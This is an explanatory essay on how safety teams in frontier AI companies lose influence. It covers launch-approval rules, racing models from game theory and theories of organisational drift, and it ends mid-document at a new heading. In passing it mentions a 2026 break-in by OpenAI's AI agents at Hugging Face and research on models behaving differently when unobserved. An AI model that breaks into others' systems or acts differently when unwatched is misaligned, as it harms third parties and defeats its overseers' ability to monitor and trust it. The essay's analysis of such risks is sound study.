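# How safety teams lose influence in AI companies, and whether that leads to catastrophe

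## What a safety team does and how it can lose its place

In October 2026, OpenAI and three safety researchers it had just fired publicly disputed the reason for the dismissals. One of the researchers wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI said that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

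This dispute is part of an older argument about frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable general AI models. These firms employ people to find and limit the dangers in their own products. A company's safety function consists of these people, their budget, and the rules they work under. Critics argue that competition weakens this function until its warnings no longer change decisions, and that an irrecoverable disaster could follow. The companies dispute this interpretation.

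### What safety staff do

Safety work continues throughout a model's life, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides it by stage. During research, staff keep models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. Once employees start using a model internally, staff test whether it behaves as intended and monitor what it does. At public release, they add protections against misuse.

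Much of the testing is for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for the gravest risks, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It counts a harm as "severe" if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of such harm through existing routes, and Critical when it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

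Before a launch, staff run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reads the report and either judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for slower, deeper tests. If the model has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists how the harm could happen, the protection against each route, how well that protection works, and how much risk remains. *Path to Astra* explains that this kind of testing led OpenAI to rate its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, the first model to get that rating, and to require stronger safeguards for it.

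Other safety staff do research. In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe the jobs they held until their dismissal. Tomek Korbak studied whether people can still follow a model's written reasoning, and why that had become harder with the newest models. Jasmine Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence about a system's risks. Mikita Balesni tested models for behaviour that their makers did not intend. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, when it investigated a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

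### Who can stop a launch

No test result stops a launch by itself. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides whether to launch and accepts any remaining risk. "Leadership" means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

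The board, which sits above OpenAI's leadership, can reverse a launch decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee can also delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. Critics doubt how effective this check is. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's corporate structure, writes that the committee "supposedly" has this right. The Future of Life Institute, in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, urged OpenAI to take away leadership's ability to override the advisory group. Even if the committee's power is real, the doubt has some force, because the committee must learn of a safety problem before it can delay a release.

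A safety team that can only advise can lose influence without anyone changing or breaking a rule. For example, a chief executive who used to take the team's advice nine times in ten might now take it five times in ten. But to get past a person with a veto, a company has to remove the person or the veto, and doing either leaves evidence.

OpenAI has proposed vetoes over the training of new models. In September 2026, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. According to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, several senior managers, including the head of safety, should each be able to veto a run, and a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority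 alert in time. This would give the head of safety a veto over training, which the advisory group does not have over launches.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also places its extra checks at the top of the company. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve if Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because it adds little to the danger that others already pose. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Trust can also request outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

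### In what sense safety is optional

Companies do a great deal of safety work, and an employee cannot simply skip the tests. But much of this work is optional for the company itself, because it rests on voluntary commitments that the company can change without breaking a law. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles catastrophic risk, a "voluntary framework". Letting outside assessors into the company, as OpenAI began to do in November 2026 (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*), is also voluntary.

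*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of such policies across the industry, lists conditions for halting development and provisions for updating the policy among their shared features. So a policy that promises to stop often also allows that promise to be rewritten. OpenAI's framework also says that OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, keep its protections stronger than the other developer's, and avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk.

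Some duties now have legal force. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. But for the details of who decides on a launch, that document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI writes for itself. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and a voluntary industry effort in the meantime.

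### The six links

Critics connect these facts in a six-step argument that starts with safety being optional and ends with catastrophe. Each step is a separate claim, with its own evidence for and against.

1. Safety is optional. A company that weakens a safety promise and meets no legal consequence supports this claim. A regulator or court that blocks a launch, or holds a company to a promise it wanted to drop, would count against it. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their commitments into law.

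2. Competition raises the cost of safety. Here the telling evidence is timing: rules that loosen when a rival draws close and hold when none is near. Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026 points that way, since the company now promises to delay a dangerous model only while it believes it has a significant lead. If companies loosened their rules just as often without a close rival, or if customers rewarded restraint, the claim would be weaker. Anthropic did rise to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after it refused the Pentagon certain military uses, Axios noted, but a few days of downloads is thin evidence.

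3. Resources and testing time shrink. Staff, computing power, and the days between a finished model and its launch are all countable, at least from inside. The comparison has to be with the size of the company and the power of its models, because a safety budget can grow every year and still fall behind. Rising spending relative to both would tell against the claim. OpenAI's new monitoring costs about 20 percent in computing overhead, Constantin reported, which is a large sum to spend on safety. But OpenAI introduced it after the Hugging Face break-in, so it is poor evidence about what companies spend before something goes wrong.

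4. Safety staff lose authority or leave. Resignations alone prove little, since people leave fast-growing firms for many reasons. It is better evidence when several people leave separately and describe the same rejected warnings, or when a head of safety starts to report to the head of product. On the other side would be successors who inherit the same powers, or new powers for those who stay. The training vetoes would be an example, if someone uses one and it holds.

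5. Warnings are reinterpreted as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for this is normalisation of deviance: people come to accept a breach of a safety norm because nothing bad has followed yet. The records would show the same anomaly recurring while the reaction grew milder, with no new finding to justify the change. An anomaly that led to a halt or a stricter rule would count against it. Astra is a hard case. Under the 2025 framework OpenAI was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it started to rewrite the framework after Astra had come near that level. This could be a line moving out of the way. Yet OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model got there.

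6. A failure meets weak defences and may be irreversible. To support the first half, investigators would have to show that a check which the company had weakened would have caught the failure. If a strong safety function would have missed it too, the chain does not explain it. Nobody can observe the second half in advance, and a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, is only indirect evidence. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" very soon. Paul Christiano now sits on the board's safety committee, so the view has weight, but his argument starts from AI that rapidly accelerates AI research. It would hold at a company whose safety staff had lost nothing.

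Evidence for one link does not establish the whole chain. If, for illustration, each link had an 80 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, the probability that all six held would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. A company can also suffer a serious failure even if none of these links holds, and a weakened safety function can do a lot of damage that falls short of catastrophe.

### Marginalisation and reorganisation

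The middle of the chain depends on distinguishing marginalisation from ordinary reorganisation, which is difficult from outside the company. The safety function is marginalised when it loses resources, information, authority or standing, whether or not anyone intends it. An ordinary reorganisation changes who does the work and whom they report to, but leaves those four intact or improves them.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the two sides hardly disagreed about the arrangement itself. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate areas such as biological and cyber risk, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI stressed that these leaders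 all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain, which could be true even if, as Constantin stressed, no single team now had an overview of all the risks.

A company that is sidelining its safety staff can look the same to outsiders as one that is only reorganising. Outsiders see team names, job titles, resignations and published policies, but they seldom see how often leadership rejects the safety staff's advice or whether testers get a model two weeks or two days before launch.

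In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that conditions for a drift towards failure are present in AI companies. They concede that departures of safety researchers and revisions of safety policies fit their theory but also fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. As a partial test, they propose checking whether policy changes follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or competitive events, which would suggest drift. The test is hard to apply to a single case such as the July reshuffle. The reshuffle came weeks after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which was clear safety information, but the Financial Times reported that the company called the reshuffle streamlining before a stock-market listing. Barkett and colleagues intend the test for a long series of revisions, where one ambiguous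 date matters less.

The useful facts about the Preparedness team are mostly internal to the company: whether someone still writes one assessment covering all the risks, whether the people who took over the team's work have the budget and access it had, and whether leadership takes their advice as often as it took the team's.

### The kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence can test the whole chain from a safety team's loss of influence to catastrophe. Formal models of competition can show when a firm gains by cutting safety, but they rely on assumptions about how firms behave. Theories of organisation explain how safety staff might lose influence even when all their colleagues mean well, but don't show that this has happened. Accident inquiries come closest to tracing an entire sequence, using documents and sworn testimony. However, they come from other industries and cover only cases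 where disaster struck, so they can't be used to estimate how often the same pressures led to no disaster. Statistical studies and experiments can compare cases with and without harm, though mostly for harms far smaller than a catastrophe.

Evidence from the AI companies is more direct but less complete. Interviews reach people who do the work, but only those willing to talk. The public record from 2023 to 2026 includes many disputed events, such as the July reshuffle, and the incidents of 2026 are few and recent. Cases in which safety staff got their way are also needed, because a list of defeats alone would make any company look as if it were drifting. There is no case of irreversible catastrophe to study, so the link to catastrophe has to rest on argument and on comparison with failures that people survived.

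## Models of competition: why firms cut safety when rivals are close

The second link in the chain is the claim that a firm gives up more for safety when it faces competition. Researchers have worked out the logic of this claim with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They specify what each firm wants and can do, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm can gain by changing only its own.

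### Two firms and one prize

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If they choose differently, the fast firm wins 80 percent of the time. A careful winner has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a fast winner has a 10 percent chance. A disaster destroys the prize and imposes a further loss of 100 on each firm, whichever of them caused it.

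If both firms are careful, each has a 49.5 percent chance of winning without a disaster, which is worth 49.5, and a 1 percent chance of losing 100, which subtracts 1. Each therefore expects 48.5. If only one is fast, the chance of disaster is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%, or 8.2 percent. The fast firm expects 72 − 8.2 = 63.8, and the careful firm expects 19.8 − 8.2 = 11.6. If both are fast, each expects 45 − 10 = 35.

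| A firm's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Firm is fast | 63.8 | 35 |

Speed has the higher payoff in both columns, so both firms choose it and each gets 35, instead of the 48.5 each would get if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends on L, each firm's loss from a disaster. Against a careful rival, being careful is the better reply when 49.5 − 0.01L is greater than 72 − 0.082L, or when L is above 312.5. Against a fast rival, it is better only when 19.8 − 0.082L is greater than 45 − 0.1L, or when L is above 1,400. The second threshold is much higher because a fast rival has already created most of the danger. Slowing down then lowers the chance of disaster only from 10 to 8.2 percent, and the firm gives up more than half its chance of the prize. Against a careful rival, speeding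 up raises the chance of disaster from 1 to 8.2 percent.

When L is between 312.5 and 1,400, a firm's best choice depends on whether it trusts its rival to be careful. If L is 500, two careful firms get 44.5 each and two fast firms get −5 each, and in both cases neither firm gains by switching alone. A firm does better by being careful only if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above about 55 percent. If L is 1,000, that threshold drops to about 13 percent.

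This middle range is a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt for anyone who takes the danger seriously. In its model, a side that expects its rival to pause prefers to pause too if the chance of losing control of the AI is high enough. A 10 percent chance is enough if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good.

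Financial losses alone may never reach the upper threshold of 1,400, though. That is fourteen times the prize, and shareholders can lose no more than their company is worth. The company's leaders may also consider the risk to their own lives, but the table leaves out harm to everyone else.

### More teams, more hostility, more information

Real developers can also cut safety partially, and there are more than two of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows for both. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

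A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI works with probability *s* and *e* measures how much it matters whose AI it is. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now has a more dangerous AI. This costs it ε/*n*. Gain and cost balance when

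*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore lower safety. A larger μ raises it, since skill then counts for more and a team gains less by skipping precautions.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
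| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when every team knows everyone's capability. The outcome then depends on the leader's margin over the second team, which Armstrong and colleagues call Δ. To overtake, the second team must be less safe than the leader by more than Δ. That is worth the risk as long as the leader's safety is above Δ/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so the leader cuts its safety to Δ/*e* to stay ahead. At full enmity, a leader with a margin of 0.5 causes a disaster half the time, and a leader with a margin of 0.1 does so nine times in ten. Anthropic's revised promise to delay a dangerous model only while it has a significant lead follows the same logic.

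Adding teams sometimes reduces the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and in a large field a weak team seldom wins. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 4, the danger is 4.0 percent with five teams and 4.7 percent with two. The field may also stay small without intervention. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) concludes from a different model that only the most competitive teams will enter a winner-takes-all race in which everyone has to invest. This is only partly reassuring, because the table shows a large rise in danger between two teams and five.

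### The Chicago model and the value of a commitment

Armstrong and colleagues assign each team's capability at random. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Investing in speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while investing in safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays the firm's arrival at AGI. The firms expect enormous value from being first, and doom harms all of them, whichever firm causes it.

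When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The same thing happens in the two-firm example when L is 500. Each firm expects to lose 5 by racing, but would expect to lose 21.2 if it alone slowed down.

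Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because firms then have enough for both speed and precautions. A government that rationed chips among a few firms could therefore increase the danger.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to go slower, because its rivals slow down too. The two-firm example shows one way this could happen. If L is 500 and one firm commits to being careful, its rival's payoff is 44.5 for being careful and 31 for being fast, so it slows down. The rival has less to gain from speed because it no longer has to keep up with a fast competitor, and more to lose because its own haste is now the main source of danger. If L is only 100, the commitment fails because the rival still chooses to be fast, for a payoff of 63.8.

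This works only if the rival believes the commitment. A voluntary commitment that a company can rewrite next year gives its rival much less reason to slow down. This is one way the first link in the chain contributes to the second.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, doubts that one firm's restraint achieves much. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three companies between the point at which AI automates machine-learning engineering and the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. In the main scenario, racing companies devote 50 percent, the period lasts 18 months, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. If all three followed a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall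 to 6 percent. If only one company adopted that slower pace, the others would reduce their share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall only to 57 percent.

A company that slows down slightly can cause its rivals to speed up. In Gan's model, rivals slow down too only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that each company keeps whether it wins or loses, where *N* is the number of companies. Any prize is large enough when there are two companies, but when there are four it has to be more than eight times that value.

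Gan also works out what keeps the companies racing. A company accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the accumulated danger by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. Impatience contributes 0.25 points and the contest for the prize contributes 7.5. The other 0.5 arises because each company counts only its own third of the danger its speed creates. Under a common rule, the hurdle would be 0.25 percent a month.

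The contest's large share of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule depends partly on Gan's assumptions. Gan set κ so that the companies would spend 50 percent on research, and took the 75 percent risk at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If that risk is 25 percent instead, the contest's average share falls from 65 percent to 44 percent.

In Gan's model, if every company raises the share of computing power it gives to safety research from 5 to 25 percent, the risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. It would fall further if the companies did not respond by racing faster. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 percent. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, because it provides for safety audits but sets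 no limit on speed.

### Trust between rivals who can watch each other

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. In its model, two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good, and advancing it further creates the danger. When the danger is low compared with the profits, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop if the other stops.

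The outcome then depends on trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational rather than a firm that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms will very probably stop.

The outcome also depends on how quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped. If firms learn this too slowly, racing forever can be an equilibrium, because neither firm can count on the other to respond in time if it stops. But at intermediate levels of trust, learning faster can do harm. Each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first, which can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately.

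In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and restart. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, and at high levels racing no longer is. The thresholds of 312.5 and 1,400 in the example follow the same pattern. Restraint is also harder when firms can hide their newest models for a while, because a firm that resumes racing can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

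That seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. But their teams choose once, so a team can use what it learns about a rival only to decide how far to cut its own safety. Firms that compete repeatedly can also use it to match a rival's restraint. AI companies release models every few months and watch each other closely, so the repeated game looks more realistic, at least until one of them believes that the next model will decide the race.

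The models also differ on the effect of better safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain. In Gan's model, companies respond by racing faster because extra speed has become less dangerous, which cancels roughly a quarter to a third of the gain. Neither result comes from observing companies.

### Do customers pay for safety?

All these models assume that safety slows a firm down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates Armstrong's model with firms in place of teams, gives the usual reason, which is that the technical standards needed for greater safety are expensive to implement. One objection is that safety also helps a firm sell its products. A hospital will not buy a model that invents drug doses, and a bank will not give an AI agent access to its systems if it deletes files without asking. If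 customers want safe products, competition should push firms towards safety, as it did with many other goods.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI governance, accepts much of this. He replies that competition will reward safety where it helps a firm win, but will lead firms to neglect the part of safety that does nothing for performance. As a contest gets tighter, some firms drop out, and those that stay spend more on winning and less on everything else they value. The pressure is strongest when rivals are nearly level, because a little extra effort can decide the result. Dafoe adds that firms may take greater risks to keep up even when they alone would bear the harm.

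A customer who buys a coding assistant benefits if it follows instructions, but benefits very little from a test of whether it could help someone else make a biological weapon. The customer also benefits very little from research into whether a model behaves differently when there are no signs that it is being watched, at least until the difference affects the customer's own work. So a company could spend more on safety every year and please its customers while its safety team does less work on catastrophic risks.

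Dafoe's reply leaves open how large the neglected part of safety work is. If safety means whatever does not help a firm compete, competing firms will neglect it almost by definition. Laws, lawsuits and public anger can also shrink the neglected part, because once a regulator demands a test, a firm must run it to stay in business.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can lead firms to release AI too early, and more often when their technologies are similar. But firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments, and then too few enter the market.

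### From models to real firms

There is little direct evidence that people behave as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers play a race in which players moved 1.5 steps in a round if they chose unsafe development and one step if they chose safe development. Each unsafe choice raised that player's own risk of a setback. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, and that players' attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

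In a later, unplanned analysis, players chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so. Players who fell behind also appeared to take more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker because the effect of a player's position in the race was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for the player's first move. The volunteers risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI company can put others in danger.

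The models are no evidence of how much safety real companies give up. Modelers assume that caution slows a company down, so their results cannot confirm that it does. They also choose the size of the prize and the probability of disaster, and Gan describes the inputs as a scenario, not as estimates of any company's risk. Company leaders disagree about these numbers, and a leader who thinks disaster is nearly impossible will race in conditions where a more worried leader would stop.

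The models also treat a firm as a single decision-maker. In the two-firm example, the firm knows that rushing raises the chance of disaster from 1 to 10 percent and weighs this against the prize. In a real company, the people who estimate that risk often do not decide whether to launch, and may want different things from those who do. The models cannot represent a firm ignoring its safety team's warning, because the firm in the model already knows everything the team knows.

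## Theories of organisation: how safety staff lose influence inside a firm

A company divides work, knowledge and authority among many people. Researchers who study organisations have found several ways this division can weaken a safety function, even if nobody in the company wants that.

### Work that is hard to measure

A company can count the features an engineer ships, but not the accidents that the engineer's testing prevented. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that paying people for measured work can draw their effort away from work that isn't measured. One of its examples is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which opponents feared would lead teachers to neglect whatever the tests missed, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

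The reasoning also applies to an engineer who spends *t*₁ hours on safety testing and *t*₂ hours on features. The effort costs the engineer *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), so an hour of one task is as tiring as an hour of the other. The company pays a bonus of α₁ for an hour's worth of testing and α₂ for an hour's worth of features. If *C*′ is the cost of one more hour of work, that hour brings the engineer α₁ − *C*′ when it goes to testing and α₂ − *C*′ when it goes to features. The engineer will therefore do both only if

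α₁ = α₂ = *C*′.

If nobody can measure testing, α₁ has to be 0. The company can then get both kinds of work only by setting α₂ to 0 as well, which means paying a fixed salary.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, say 40 hours a week for a salaried engineer. The engineer does not mind how those hours are divided, and so divides them as the employer wishes, perhaps 30 on features and 10 on testing. If the employer adds even a small bonus for features, the engineer stops testing and works more than 40 hours, and every figure the company collects improves.

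The result depends on the two tasks competing for time. If work on one makes the other easier, rewarding the measurable task helps both. For example, an engineer who checks a product for reliability may also find dangerous flaws. The model therefore predicts neglect mainly of safety work that does little to improve the product. Allan Dafoe expects competition to reduce the same kind of work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to put the hard-to-measure tasks into one job and the easy-to-measure tasks into another, and to give strong incentives only for the second job. This is a good argument for having a separate safety team. But the same problem can recur among managers. Suppose a board judges a manager by revenue and launch dates, and the manager divides staff and computing power between a product team and a safety team. Like the engineer with the bonus, that manager has an incentive to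 favour the work that is measured, which here is the product team's.

Rules can protect some work that rewards cannot. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that employers should restrict what people may do most tightly where performance is hardest to measure. For example, a rule that no model launches before the testers finish protects testing time even if nobody can measure its value, as long as the people in a hurry to launch cannot waive it.

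### Accidents that do not happen

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen detailed case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to explain why companies keep cutting prevention. The title quotes an engineer at a car company who spoke to the two MIT researchers.

In Repenning and Sterman's account, output depends on how many hours people work and on the capability of the process, which includes the state of the machines and the skill of the staff. Capability builds up and wears away slowly. When a manager moves hours from maintenance to production, output rises at once and capability hardly changes. They call this the "grace period". Later the machines break down more often and output drops, so the manager moves even more hours out of maintenance.

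This can easily lead managers to overestimate how well pressure works. Suppose a manager presses each factory worker for six more hours of production a week. The workers find two hours by skipping breaks and four by skipping training and maintenance. The manager sees all six hours but not where the four came from, and concludes that pressure works three times as well as it does. When breakdowns follow months later, the people who rescue troubled projects get the praise. Some become senior managers and promote others like themselves, so prevention loses status as well as time.

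Some companies did escape. DuPont plants that adopted a planned maintenance programme cut their direct maintenance costs by an average of 20 percent, while costs at 23 comparable plants without it rose by 7 percent. At a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, the same approach raised maintenance costs by 30 percent in the first six months, but the average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58.

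Pumps at Lima had failed more than 640 times in 1991, though, so managers could watch the number fall. A team that works to prevent rare disasters has no such number. If it halves the yearly risk of a serious accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, the chance of five years without one is 95 percent (0.99⁵) with the team and 90 percent (0.98⁵) without it. A chief executive who initially saw a 50 percent chance that the team was effective should raise that to only about 51 percent after five accident-free years. The accident-free record would have to last 68 years to be twice as likely with an effective team as with a useless one. Yet if an accident would cost $10 billion, an effective team saves an expected $100 million a year from the start.

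The chief executive would learn more from an accident than from years without one. The chance of at least one accident in five years is about 5 percent if the team is effective and 10 percent if it is useless. After an accident, the chief executive should lower the probability that the team is effective from 50 to 34 percent. An effective team can therefore lose a lot of standing through bad luck, even though years of success would have gained it very little.

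A company can get better evidence by counting its near misses and the flaws its testers find. But testers who are rewarded for the number of flaws they find have a reason to look for easy ones. People may also take a near miss as proof that the defences work, a possibility psychologists have tested in experiments.

### Drift towards the limit

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety scientist Jens Rasmussen described how ordinary work can make a whole organisation unsafe. He pictured work as having three boundaries. A company that crosses the economic boundary fails, and one that crosses the workload boundary asks more of its staff than they can do. The third boundary is the limit of safe operation. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job, and both tend to move the work towards the safety limit. People try small variations every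 day and keep those that save money or effort, so they may cross the limit before they know where it is if nothing marks it.

Backup defences can hide this movement. If a plant has three protections against a leak and one stops working, nothing leaks and perhaps nobody notices. One worker's shortcut may then be safe only if people in other departments have not taken shortcuts too. Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in Belgium. Different people had decided on the ship's equipment, truck loads, passenger numbers, timetable and docking, and none of them could easily see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen argued that in such a system, preventing the final mistake would probably only have delayed the accident until someone made another.

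Safety campaigns counter this pressure only while they last. Extra safety margins also tend to disappear, because people adapt to them. Rasmussen thought it more promising to show people where the limit is and let them practise working near it. The danger thresholds in AI companies' policies are an attempt to show where the limit is, but they can do so only for dangers that testers know how to measure.

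*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduced the drift. This shows that the account is coherent, but a simulation built from a theory is weak evidence that real companies behave that way.

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance in her study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. It explains how people can gradually accept more risk without feeling reckless. In her account, engineers find damage that the design does not allow for, study it, and judge the risk acceptable for the next flight. When that flight returns safely, they come to see the damage as normal, and each new decision looks reasonable compared with the one before. But safe flights are poor evidence of safety when disasters are rare. If every flight had a 2 percent chance of disaster, there would still be about a two in three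 chance that twenty flights in a row would return safely.

Drift can also reverse the burden of proof. At first, people who want to launch have to show that it is safe, but after enough successes, people who want to wait have to show that it is unsafe. Suppose the evidence on 100 planned launches shows that 60 are safe and 5 are unsafe, and is unclear on the other 35. The original rule would stop 40 launches, while the reversed rule would stop 5. The safety staff still do the same tests and attend the same meetings, but they have lost most of their influence. The loss is greatest for a new technology, because more cases are unclear.

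### Information that never comes together

Even a company with the right burden of proof can make a bad decision if the evidence does not reach the people who decide. One cause is what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, in which division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from decision-makers without anyone hiding it. For example, a tester might know that an AI model behaves strangely when it works unattended for several days, while a salesperson might know that a large customer plans to use it that way. Neither has any particular reason to talk to the other, and the executive who approves the sale reads a one-page summary from each department.

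So encouraging people to speak up is not enough. The Field Guide, an online guide to research on psychological safety, points out that the contractor's engineers raised concerns before Challenger's launch. But the relevant information never came together in one place, and people already saw the damage as normal.

Deliberate concealment needs a different remedy from structural secrecy. At one company that Repenning and Sterman studied, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club". Each hid known defects, hoping that a colleague's would come out first and give everyone else more time. Protecting people who admit problems would help in such a case. To overcome structural secrecy, somebody needs the job of putting together information from across the firm, and the access to do it.

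### Mistake or calculation

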